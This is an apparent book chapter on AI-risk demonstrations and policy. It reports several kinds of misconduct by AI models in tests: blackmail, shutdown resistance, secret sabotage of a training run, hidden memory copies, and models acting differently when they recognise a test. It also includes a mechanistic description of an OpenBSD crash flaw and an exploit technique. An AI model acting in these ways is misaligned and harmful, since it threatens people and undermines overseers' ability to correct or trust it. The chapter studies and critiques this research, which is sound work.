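A weak model can supply an existence proof and can also show that a particular remedy fails. If a company claims that its safety training removes deception, a small model that stays deceptive after the same training is a counterexample, and the company has to explain why its own model is different. A remedy's success on a model organism is weaker evidence, because the trait may have been fragile, and pirate training shows how fragile some of these traits are.

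Model organisms are also good for studying causes, because researchers know what they put in and can change one thing at a time, as in the security-course version of Betley's experiment. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) compares this to biology, where researchers value laboratory animals for experimental control rather than for how well they represent life in the wild. The 2026 studies add that a finding should hold across several training methods before anyone relies on it.

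No model organism can show how often a trait appears in ordinary systems, because the researchers chose to produce it. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* proposed estimating this indirectly, using how hard a failure is to produce as a measure of how likely it is. For example, if ordinary training always removed planted deception, that would suggest deception is unlikely to arise in practice. This inference now looks unreliable whether the trait proves easy or hard to remove, because a trait added at the end of training may be much easier to remove than one that formed along with the rest of the model, or may differ from it in other ways.

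Results from weak models are a poor guide to stronger ones. In *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors were harder to remove from larger models, but in the Llama replication the most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model. According to the 2023 proposal itself, a sufficiently capable deceptive model might behave well even in experiments designed to make it misbehave. An official can therefore use this research to reject a company's assurance that it has trained a problem away, but not to estimate how likely the company's next model is to have the problem. Estimating that likelihood requires testing the models companies sell, with no harmful trait added, in scenarios that give them a reason to misbehave.

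## Staged tests of blackmail and shutdown resistance

In one well-known experiment from 2025, AI models already on sale threatened to reveal an executive's affair. In another that year, models interfered with a mechanism that was about to switch them off. Nobody had trained these models to misbehave. The executive was fictional and the shutdown was part of an exercise, so no one could get hurt.

Anthropic meant the blackmail experiment as a demonstration. A member of its alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Palisade Research, which ran the shutdown experiment, briefs people outside the field on the risks of AI and looks for results that will mean something to them.

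### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic first reported the blackmail in May 2025, in the system card, or technical report, that it published with Claude Opus 4. The model played an assistant at an invented company, whose emails implied that another AI would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. According to the passage Willison quotes, Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails described its replacement as more capable and sharing its values.

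In June, researchers from Anthropic and several other institutions extended the test to 16 models in *Agentic Misalignment*. *Good Models, Bad Choices*, in the newsletter The Batch, describes the setup. Each model's task was to promote American industrial competitiveness. It then read emails showing that the company was turning to a "global perspective" and would replace the model immediately, and that the executive in charge was hiding an affair. The scenario also discouraged milder responses; for example, the model learned that the company's other decision-makers were unavailable and that writing to them would not change their minds. A run counted as blackmail only if another AI model judged it attempted blackmail and an automatic check found threatening words in an email to the right address.

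Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79% (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). Particle.news' *Anthropic’s Study Finds Most Leading AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail* gives much lower rates for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (12%) and OpenAI's o3 (9%) and o4-mini (1%), although the researchers had adapted the scenario for these models. Anthropic argued that the consistency across developers pointed to a fundamental risk rather than one company's mistake. The rates were only loosely consistent, ranging from 1% to 96%, but models from every major developer resorted to blackmail at least sometimes.

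In the study's control conditions, which had neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception. VentureBeat reported that either one alone was enough to produce harmful behaviour. Some models blackmailed the executive even when their replacement would have the same goals and do the job better. Explicit orders not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage reduced the blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

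These comparisons show that the models don't blackmail just anyone whose secrets they happen to read. But the models may have only been continuing a dramatic story, and the comparisons can't exclude this because removing the threat also removes the drama. The models' written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. Grok 3 Beta called its plan "risky and unethical" before carrying it out, so the blackmail is unlikely to have been a simple blunder, but a model continuing a thriller could write the same reasoning for a character.

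The researchers tried two other scenarios. In one, all 16 models leaked a military contractor's confidential documents in at least some runs. In the other, the executive was trapped in a server room, and most models cancelled the emergency alert that would have saved him. Anthropic itself called this scenario "extremely contrived".

The researchers also acknowledged that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" in the main test, and that real work usually offers better alternatives. They had left out safeguards such as human review of the model's actions, and they knew of no case of this behavior outside the laboratory. The Batch called the findings "corner cases" and took the need for a skilled team to produce them as a sign of safety.

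That conclusion was too reassuring, because few companies in June 2025 let an AI read everybody's email and act on it unsupervised, so the absence of real cases was weak evidence. A year later, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cited a real attempt at coercion. An AI agent had submitted a change to matplotlib, free software maintained by volunteers, and one of the maintainers rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. It was running on OpenClaw, a program that gives an AI broad permissions and tools. One incident doesn't show that blackmail is common, but this one is harder to attribute to a scenario scripted by researchers.

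### Evidence made for an audience

The Anthropic team member also told Lewis-Kraus that the team wanted results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about misalignment. A critic could fairly ask whether anyone should trust an experiment with that purpose.

The researchers' purpose can affect which experiment they run and when they stop adjusting it, although it can't change how often a model sent a threatening email, and they released their code so that others could check. This is the same selection problem as in Palisade's competition. The 96% therefore describes how Opus 4 behaved in one scenario, and an official can infer almost nothing from it about how often an AI assistant will blackmail its employer.

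Comparisons within the scenario are more reliable. It is still informative that the threat of replacement alone was enough to prompt misbehavior, and that more than a third of the attempts went ahead despite a direct order against them. A team that only wanted to frighten people would have had little reason to publish the control in which nearly every model behaved well.

The engineers behind the Aurora test in Idaho also wanted a result that would impress officials. Their motive mattered less because anyone with the right training could verify why the generator broke. But the disputed part of the blackmail test is the setup the researchers invented, which gave the model a reason to do harm and no better option.

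The experiment was still useful for an audience that had never heard of the problem, because it showed that a commercial chatbot can threaten someone without being told to. But a minister who reads about it may remember the percentage without the conditions. The headline of Nolan's article gave a blackmail rate of "up to 96%", while the forced choice came later in the text.

### Palisade's shutdown tests

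Palisade's shutdown test was much simpler than the blackmail scenario, which needed a cast of characters. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosopher's critique of such evidence, summarises the fullest version of the test, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade. They gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems, which it could do only by interfering with the shutdown mechanism.

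OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told models beforehand to allow a shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when they explained that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and to 2% when they said that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

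Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind had meanwhile built their own version of the test to find out why models resisted. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports what Gemini 2.5 Pro did under different sets of instructions, with 1,000 runs for each set. The researchers used a stricter standard than Palisade, counting anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even a brief look around before complying.

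| Version of the test | Runs with immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Shutdown warning during the task, no earlier instruction about it | 7% |
| Earlier instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Earlier instruction that shutdown comes before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one after a wipe | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown request comes after the task | 100% |

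OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run of the last three versions, with 500 runs each. (No failures in 1,000 runs means that the true rate of failure is probably below 0.3%. It doesn't mean that the rate is zero.)

The model might have resisted shutdown because it placed some value on its own survival, or only because it was trying to finish the user's task. Palisade's first version can't distinguish between these explanations, because both make resistance likely. The fourth row of the table is evidence for the second, because a model that valued survival should resist more when it faces a permanent wipe, and Gemini did not resist at all. Gemini's written reasoning also supports the second explanation, since in the runs where it failed to comply it usually mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress.

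Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, but some resistance remained. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of DeepMind ran Palisade's wording in their setup and confirmed that it worked less well than their own. The two groups disagree less than the headlines implied, partly because they tested different models. Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that remained under Palisade's instructions, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not test it. A Palisade researcher later said the group had never claimed to have found a survival drive and agreed that the models were mostly trying to complete the task.

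### Whether finishing the task is reassuring

Some worried researchers fear instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same intermediate steps, rather than a survival drive. An AI with almost any task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't finish the task afterwards. One critic of Google DeepMind's analysis argued that the maths test showed this reasoning. He thought the clearer instructions worked because current models give explicit orders more weight than the advantages of staying on. Developers can forbid one harmful shortcut this way, but they can't list every shortcut in advance, and he expected the underlying reasoning to grow stronger as companies train models on longer tasks.

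One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a model may resist shutdown because it works out that being shut down will stop its current task, or because it acquired a general habit of preserving itself in training. The first explanation fit the tests completely, so he no longer counted them as evidence of a general habit. The critic replied that he saw no real difference, since a model only has to notice that the same reasoning applies to more and more tasks.

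The DeepMind researcher was right about what this experiment shows, because a behaviour that disappears when someone states the priorities clearly is weak evidence of a stubborn disposition. The critic's forecast about stronger systems could be correct even if these results don't support it. The DeepMind researchers also described the danger as one of accidents, in which an agent does harm because nobody told it precisely what mattered most. People often give unclear instructions, and an agent with no wish to survive could still do a lot of damage if it had access to real systems.

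Thorstad is more sceptical, and argues that the shutdown tests are little evidence about catastrophe because no significant harm depended on whether the models complied, the tests came from one study of one task, one model out of 13 accounted for most of the resistance, and clearer instructions eliminated it. His first reason is the strongest, since a model that keeps solving maths problems after a shutdown notice might still stop if its actions were about to kill people. His point about the single model applies only to the runs with instructions, because without them three of the most capable models, from two companies, resisted nearly every time.

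### How Palisade chooses what to show

A critic on AI-safety forums described Palisade's method as a short computer program: think of an experiment, keep changing it until it looks scary, then publish. He granted that an organisation could work this way and still describe every result honestly, but asked what happens to an audience that sees only the results scary enough to publish.

A member of Palisade's staff said the description was close but missed something important. The staff member said Palisade publishes what it finds interesting or surprising, and would publish a result that undercut its own case. It looks for behaviour to investigate that current models can produce, that corresponds to a step in Palisade's own account of how AI could take over, and that non-experts can understand and find compelling. The result must also not mislead anyone who later looks into the details. The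 critic pointed out that nearly everything Palisade had published before 2025 was alarming and had little to do with a takeover by AI agents. The staff member largely accepted this, and said the group had since moved away from "scary demos".

The idea for the shutdown test came from an internal Palisade memo asking for demonstrations of instrumental convergence. Palisade's briefers could persuade people that AI would become very capable, but had only thought experiments to explain why it would turn against anyone. They had noticed that listeners took "this actually happened" much more seriously than a hypothetical argument, even if it had happened in an artificial setup. The staff member conceded that the result "doesn't really" show what the memo had asked for, but Palisade published it because it was surprising.

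Another Palisade researcher acknowledged that outsiders are right to ask how long someone searched before finding a result. He said the shutdown behaviour had turned up in about the second thing the group tried. If a harmless model has a 10% chance of doing something alarming in any one scenario, a team that tries two scenarios has a 19% chance of getting an alarming result, while a team that tries twenty has an 88% chance. The published result could look identical in both cases. Demonstrators could remove much of the doubt by reporting every scenario they tried, including those where nothing alarming happened.

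Palisade's staff expect to learn little from many of their own tests. A staff member said that if models failed a test of copying themselves in 2026, the result would not change Palisade's views much, because the group expects models to succeed in some later year. Palisade's continued confidence is therefore not a sign that its tests keep supporting its views.

One of Palisade's most effective demonstrations frightens hardly anyone. At briefings, staff give the group a simple cipher and some time to work on it. Then they give the same cipher to DeepSeek's R1 model, and people watch it test hypotheses until it succeeds, usually faster than they did. Guests often arrive insisting that AI can't be creative or can't really think, and they stop raising this objection afterwards. An earlier version used a graduate-level maths problem and failed because nobody could follow it. The cipher is harmless,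 and R1 was far from the most dangerous system available. The exercise works because it addresses a specific doubt and because the audience has just tried the task themselves. But it only demonstrates a capability, and an official who accepts that AI can reason may still not accept that it might misbehave.

### The comparison with talking apes

In July 2025, a month after Anthropic's study, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute criticised this whole field of research in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They examined claims that models "scheme", meaning that they secretly and strategically pursue aims their developers don't want, and compared the research behind these claims to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

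The ape research began with great excitement. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". A gorilla called Koko learned more than a thousand signs. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild apes. But when he recorded and counted everything Nim signed, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", 16 signs long, was a repetitive demand for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

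Summerfield and colleagues saw four of the same weaknesses in research on scheming.

They thought it relied too much on anecdotes. In one well-known anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test that keeps out bots, and lied to him about being blind. It is less widely known that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model couldn't. As of July 2025, none of the main papers they discussed appeared to have gone through formal peer review.

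The critics also found that many studies lacked proper controls. In Palisade's study of models that cheat at chess, o3 tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74% of games, which the critics accepted as cheating. But the study also counted unexpected moves as cheating, and those may just be bad moves. As a control for the shutdown test, the critics proposed a mundane version of the same conflict, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. If the model wavers there too, then wavering between contradictory instructions is ordinary behaviour, and only the cover story makes the shutdown version seem sinister.

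Their third complaint was that nobody had said clearly what would count as scheming. If a model is told to reach a goal at all costs and takes the only route left open, it might be scheming or just following instructions. They noted that the blackmail study acknowledged in its supplementary material that the scenario put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways to reach its goal.

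Finally, they objected to language that credits models with human minds, such as the statement in Anthropic's study that models are "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". Like Filan, who interviewed Hubinger about *Sleeper Agents*, they compared a model to an actor playing a part. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) has since examined whether such wording affects the public, using part of Anthropic's description of the blackmail experiment, including its claim that the behaviour came from "deliberate strategic reasoning". Some researchers still use such language. Fortune (2026) reported that University of California researchers found that models acted to keep other models running and suggested that the cause might be "AI solidarity".

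Summerfield and colleagues said these criticisms would apply unevenly across the field, and they do apply unevenly to these two experiments. Anthropic's study was more than an anecdote because it reported rates and had control conditions, but it didn't test the same conflict in an undramatic scenario. Palisade's original test also lacked that control, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda removed the conflict while keeping the shutdown by moving the shutdown request to the end of the task. This was the sort of control the critics had wanted, and it supported their suspicion that conflicting instructions explained Palisade's result.

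Summerfield and colleagues conceded that their comparison with apes breaks down in one respect: AI models improve every few months and apes don't, so a study that waits for every possible control could be useless by the time it appears. They still thought the field had gone too far towards speed. They also rejected the argument that the stakes justify treating any sign of scheming as real, saying that this invites groupthink and that work which turns out not to be credible damages everyone who studies the risk. They insisted throughout that they took the risk seriously and did not think scheming impossible.

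They were less convincing about instruction-following. They argued that misbehavior is much less worrying if a model is only obeying orders, since people can tell it what to do. The shutdown results support them, but in the blackmail test the model still resorted to blackmail 37% of the time after a direct order not to. Their comparison with apes also has a limit that they did not discuss. The only question about Nim was whether he understood his signs, and nothing else depended on the answer. But a threatening email from an AI agent reaches a real person whether the model had a motive or was only playing a part. These controls are still worth the trouble because knowing the motive helps predict when the agent will do it again.

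### When the model recognises the test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently in real use. In one version of the blackmail experiment, the researchers asked Claude to judge whether the situation was real. According to VentureBeat, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it concluded the situation was a test.

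The simplest explanation for the difference is that the model behaves better when it thinks someone is watching, which would mean that tests understate the danger. The runs may also have differed from the start, since the researchers did not assign them to the two groups. For example, the model may have written that everything was real because it had already settled into the story. Both figures are also well below the 96% from the main experiment, so asking the model whether the scenario was real may itself have made blackmail less likely.

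A later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, told its evaluators during one test, "I think you're testing me". Fortune (2025) reported that such remarks appeared in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, and Anthropic called them an "urgent sign" that it needed more realistic scenarios. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found that patterns associated with "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and became active when the model read the blackmail emails.

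When Anthropic then suppressed these patterns, the model's blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from zero to about 7%, according to Lynch and colleagues. This is better evidence than the comparison between 55.1% and 6.5%, because the researchers changed the model's recognition of the test themselves. It suggests part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended on recognising the test. However, the effect was small, and altering a model's internal activity may have side effects.

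Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In the DeepMind tests, Gemini often speculated that the shutdown notice was a trick and that the real puzzle was to finish the maths in spite of it. This kind of speculation appeared in 89% of the runs in which Gemini was told to allow a shutdown but did not comply at once. A model that treats the warning as part of a game has a reason to get around it. Recognition therefore probably lowered the blackmail figures and raised the shutdown-resistance figures, so no single correction can apply to both.

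If a model can detect tests, a clean result is weak evidence that it is safe. As with any failed attempt to demonstrate danger, finding nothing means little when the testers were likely to miss the danger even if it was there.

### What newer models do

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* concludes that earlier models' blackmail came mostly from the first stage of training, in which a model learns from existing text, and that later training had failed to remove it. The later training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and did not cover situations in which the model uses tools and acts. In a separate statement quoted in heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, the company blamed "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving".

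This partly vindicates the sceptics who said the models were acting out a familiar story. But a model that has learned such a story can still send a blackmail threat if it has access to a company's email.

Anthropic's attempts to train away the misbehaviour also show that a perfect score may mean little. Training a model on good behaviour in scenarios very like the test reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Adding an explanation of the model's values to each example reduced it to 3%. Examples in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked equally well with about one twenty-eighth of the data, although they looked nothing like the test. They also improved the model's behaviour on a broader assessment, so they probably did more than teach it to pass the test. Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios close to the test, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved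 much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

Haiku 4.5, the first model in the run of perfect scores, is a doubtful case for another reason. According to its system card, excerpted on Willison's blog, Anthropic would not report full results for the blackmail scenarios because the model had so often remarked that they were tests. The company did not trust the results to show what the model would do in a real emergency. Anthropic still acknowledges that its methods can't rule out a Claude model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

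The old scenario was no longer very useful, so Lynch and colleagues looked for new ones in the summer of 2026. In one, an AI company asks a model to help with a training run that the model objects to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. Ten other models never interfered secretly in 20 runs each, though most of them sometimes blocked the work and told the team. Twenty runs without secret interference are compatible with a true rate of up to about one in seven, so they don't show that a model is safe.

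The team also tried a new kind of shutdown test. Gemini was instructed to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. When the operator began the shutdown, the model saved copies of its memory and kept one secret. The DeepMind researchers had found that an earlier Gemini model always complied when clearly instructed to, but had warned that resistance might return in a different setting. This is the kind of case they had in mind, though it is a single transcript and the instruction was less emphatic than theirs.

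Lynch and colleagues were more open about selection than most earlier demonstrators. They wrote that their search "was deliberately aimed at finding interesting failures", that they had adjusted the scenarios against particular models, and that a low rate of misbehaviour in another model might only mean they had not found its weak point. For their main examples they chose transcripts in which the model did not mention a test, but they acknowledged that it might have recognised one without saying so. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs in the training scenario. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to support any conclusion.

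The 2025 experiments used models that were already on sale and put nobody in danger. But if Anthropic is right about where the behaviour came from, each retelling adds to the stories about scheming AI from which later models learn. It is hard to trace any law or vote to either experiment. The clearest practical response came from Anthropic, which changed how it trains its models and has since made such training standard. This training also made the demonstration harder to repeat. If a policymaker asked today to see a current Claude model blackmail the executive, the model would probably not do it, and the policymaker could not tell whether it had improved or had recognised a famous test.

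## Claude Mythos Preview and the change in White House policy

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws in software that much of the world uses every day. Unlike the blackmail tests, which took place at an invented company, the result demonstrated a capability on real software in isolation, the third rung of the ladder of realism. That day, the US Treasury Secretary was already warning bank chiefs about the model.

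### What the model found

The flaws were zero-days, meaning the software's developers did not know about them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found some in every major operating system and every major web browser. One had been in FFmpeg, a program many services use to handle video, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine. The oldest flaw was 27 years old and came from OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

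The OpenBSD flaw was subtle, and it let an attacker crash a machine remotely. When OpenBSD sends data to another computer, it keeps a list of gaps, the stretches that the other computer has not yet acknowledged. An acknowledgement that covers a gap deletes it, and one that reaches past everything acknowledged so far can add a new gap at the end. If a single acknowledgement deletes the only gap and also adds a new one, OpenBSD tries to attach the new gap to an entry that no longer exists, and the machine crashes. This should be impossible, because the acknowledgement would have to start both below the gap and above the highest point acknowledged so far. But OpenBSD compared two positions by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign, which gives the wrong answer when they are about two billion apart. It also didn't check where an acknowledgement started, so an attacker could place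 the start that far away and make both comparisons come out true.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the simple method that found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. The Anthropic team put a program and its source code on a machine with no internet connection and asked the model, in a short paragraph, to find a vulnerability. Many copies of the model worked at once, each starting from a different file. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, though nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

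To attack a system, a hacker needs both a flaw and an exploit, which is a program that takes advantage of the flaw. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but hardly ever wrote a working exploit. When the team gave it flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Carlini and colleagues had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for this, and they attribute the skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning. They also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by morning. That is a striking claim about how much the model helps non-experts, but it is an anecdote with no comparison group.

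Anthropic decided against a general release because it did not yet have safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs. Instead, it gave access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. These groups were to find and fix software flaws before other developers had similar models, which Anthropic expected soon. Anthropic called the scheme Project Glasswing and committed up to $100 million in free use of the model.

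This arrangement kept the risk of the demonstration fairly low, because Anthropic reported flaws to the people who could fix them and described only those already fixed. Rival laboratories and capable hackers still learned from the announcement what a model could now do, the same risk that the Franck Report had warned of in demonstrating an atomic bomb. But rivals were already close behind. OpenAI soon gave selected organisations GPT-5.5 Cyber, which had abilities similar to those of Mythos, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

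### What outsiders could check

When Anthropic made its announcement, developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws. The company withheld the rest because publishing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify.

As a partial substitute, Anthropic published hashes for many of the secret flaws and exploits. A hash is a short string calculated from a document, and nobody can practically produce the same string from a different document. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Anyone could then recalculate the hash and confirm that Anthropic already had the document in April. This prevents a company from inventing its evidence afterwards, but it didn't prove in April that the documents described real flaws.

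The claim of "thousands" of serious flaws depended on extrapolation. Security contractors working for Anthropic had reviewed 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that, if the rest were similar, the model had found more than a thousand critical flaws. But Anthropic first sent its reviewers the flaws that looked most severe, so the 198 reports were not a random sample.

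The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had access to the model, so it did not have to rely on Anthropic's account. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, about 20 hours' work for a human professional. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of its 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but even one success would have proved that the capability exists.

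AISI's test network had no defenders watching it, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers had given it access to the network at the start. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, and said nobody could yet tell whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The model also failed a second exercise, which simulated industrial equipment. In May, AISI tested a newer version that completed the company network exercise in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial exercise in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

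### The marketing objection

Anthropic sells AI models and was rumoured in April to be close to selling shares to the public, so a frightening announcement was good publicity. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prolific critic of AI companies, wrote the day after the announcement that "we were played". The AI pioneer Yann LeCun called the affair "BS from self-delusion", according to Telecomlive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in an interview he posted as *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, called the fear mostly marketing hype and thought many smaller models were just as capable.

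The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells* (2026) quotes David Sacks, who headed President Trump's council of technology advisers, as saying both that the world had no choice but to take the threat seriously and that Anthropic "has a history of scare tactics". His reaction makes sense because a company that benefits from alarm might raise one whether or not the danger was real. The alarm alone is therefore weak evidence, and a listener should look for evidence that the company could not easily have produced without the capability.

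Besides his suspicion about motive, Marcus objected in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that the testers had turned off sandboxing, which confines a program so that someone who breaks into one part of a computer can't reach the rest. Anthropic's technical post described a harder case, a browser exploit that combined four flaws and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. But it did not name the browser, so readers had to trust the company. AISI tested on undefended networks, so its results did not rebut Marcus's broader complaint that the tests were easier than real life.

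He also argued that open-weight models, which anyone can download, could already do a fair amount of the same work. Most sceptics took this point from Stanislav Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort's company, AISLE, sells a rival system for finding flaws, so it too had a commercial interest in the argument. AISLE showed eight cheaper models the code containing Anthropic's most impressive find, a 17-year-old flaw that gave an attacker full control of machines running the FreeBSD operating system. All eight spotted it. Most of them struggled with the subtler OpenBSD flaw, and one described the code as "robust", but a small open model explained the whole chain of errors.

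These models had a large head start because AISLE had already picked out the relevant code. A reader pointed out a worse problem, which Fort then tested by showing six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each. Three of them reported a flaw every time, just as they had with the original code. Those three were equally likely to report a flaw whether or not it was there, so the likelihood ratio was 1 and their success on the original code was no evidence that they could detect the flaw. Only one model was right in every run on both versions.

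AISLE answered part of the criticism within weeks. In its *System Over Model*, small models detected the FreeBSD flaw while searching a whole codebase, without being told where to look. In *System Over Model, Tested*, an independent researcher, clearbluejar, repeated this on about 50 files with two open models. One model found the flaw on a second run, but the system produced so many false alarms that the finding was hard to pick out.

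Small open models can therefore find at least some of what Mythos Preview found, if people or other software sort through the results. Writing the exploit is harder. The FreeBSD attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the flaw let an attacker send only about 304 at a time, so Mythos Preview split the attack across 15 messages. When Fort described the problem to the other models, none suggested this. Some proposed other workarounds, which he did not test, and he accepted that Mythos was better at this kind of invention.

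If the sceptics are right about small models, the danger is more widespread than Anthropic claimed. That would weaken the case for withholding Mythos Preview, since attackers could use other models, but it would also support the claim that mattered to the banks, that AI has made break-ins easier. LeCun and Schneier used the same evidence to calm people down, but it doesn't really justify their reassurance.

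Marcus still questioned whether the model was more than an incremental improvement. On AISI's company network, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16, a solid but unspectacular gain. On the Firefox test, the ratio was about 90 to 1. These results can both be true because an attack is a chain of steps that all have to work, so a modest improvement in skill can turn a model that almost never finishes an attack into one that often does. For example, a model with a 90% chance of getting through each of 32 steps completes the chain about 3% of the time, while one with a 96% chance per step completes it about 27% of the time.

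Later tests suggested that AI models' cyber capabilities had improved substantially. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. By May, both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded" that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump. Because GPT-5.5 also exceeded the earlier pace, the result supports one of the sceptics' claims, that Mythos was less exceptional than the coverage suggested.

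No test could settle what Anthropic's motive was. In June, when Anthropic put a model of this class on general sale with added safeguards, Marcus summed up the pattern in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* as "Scare, hype, release". He compared it with OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back its model GPT-2, in which several of Anthropic's future founders took part. But Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release such models once it had better safeguards, so both an honest company and a cynical one would have made the June release.

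### From the bank meeting to the June order

President Trump began his second term by removing constraints on AI. In January 2025 he revoked President Biden's 2023 order, which required developers of the largest models to share their safety results with the government. The federal AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and observers expected its focus to shift from safety to accelerating AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI kept testing models, but the White House prioritized rapid progress and beating China. By April 2026 the White House was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk.

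Officials believed the company despite that quarrel. On 7 April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Citigroup, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and other large banks to the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks were protecting themselves against Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Anthropic had been briefing US officials privately, and AISI's results were not yet public, so Bessent and Powell probably relied on what the company had said and whatever the government had learned on its own. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model "until our officials have figured everything out". The Bank of Canada held a similar meeting that Friday.

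Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that several government agencies were also asking for access to the model by mid-April. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the same Defense Department that was fighting Anthropic in court, was soon one of roughly 50 organisations with access. When Anthropic proposed adding about 70 companies, the White House objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint". Meanwhile, White House staff were drafting guidance to let agencies get around the supply-chain label, a change that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called "a 180".

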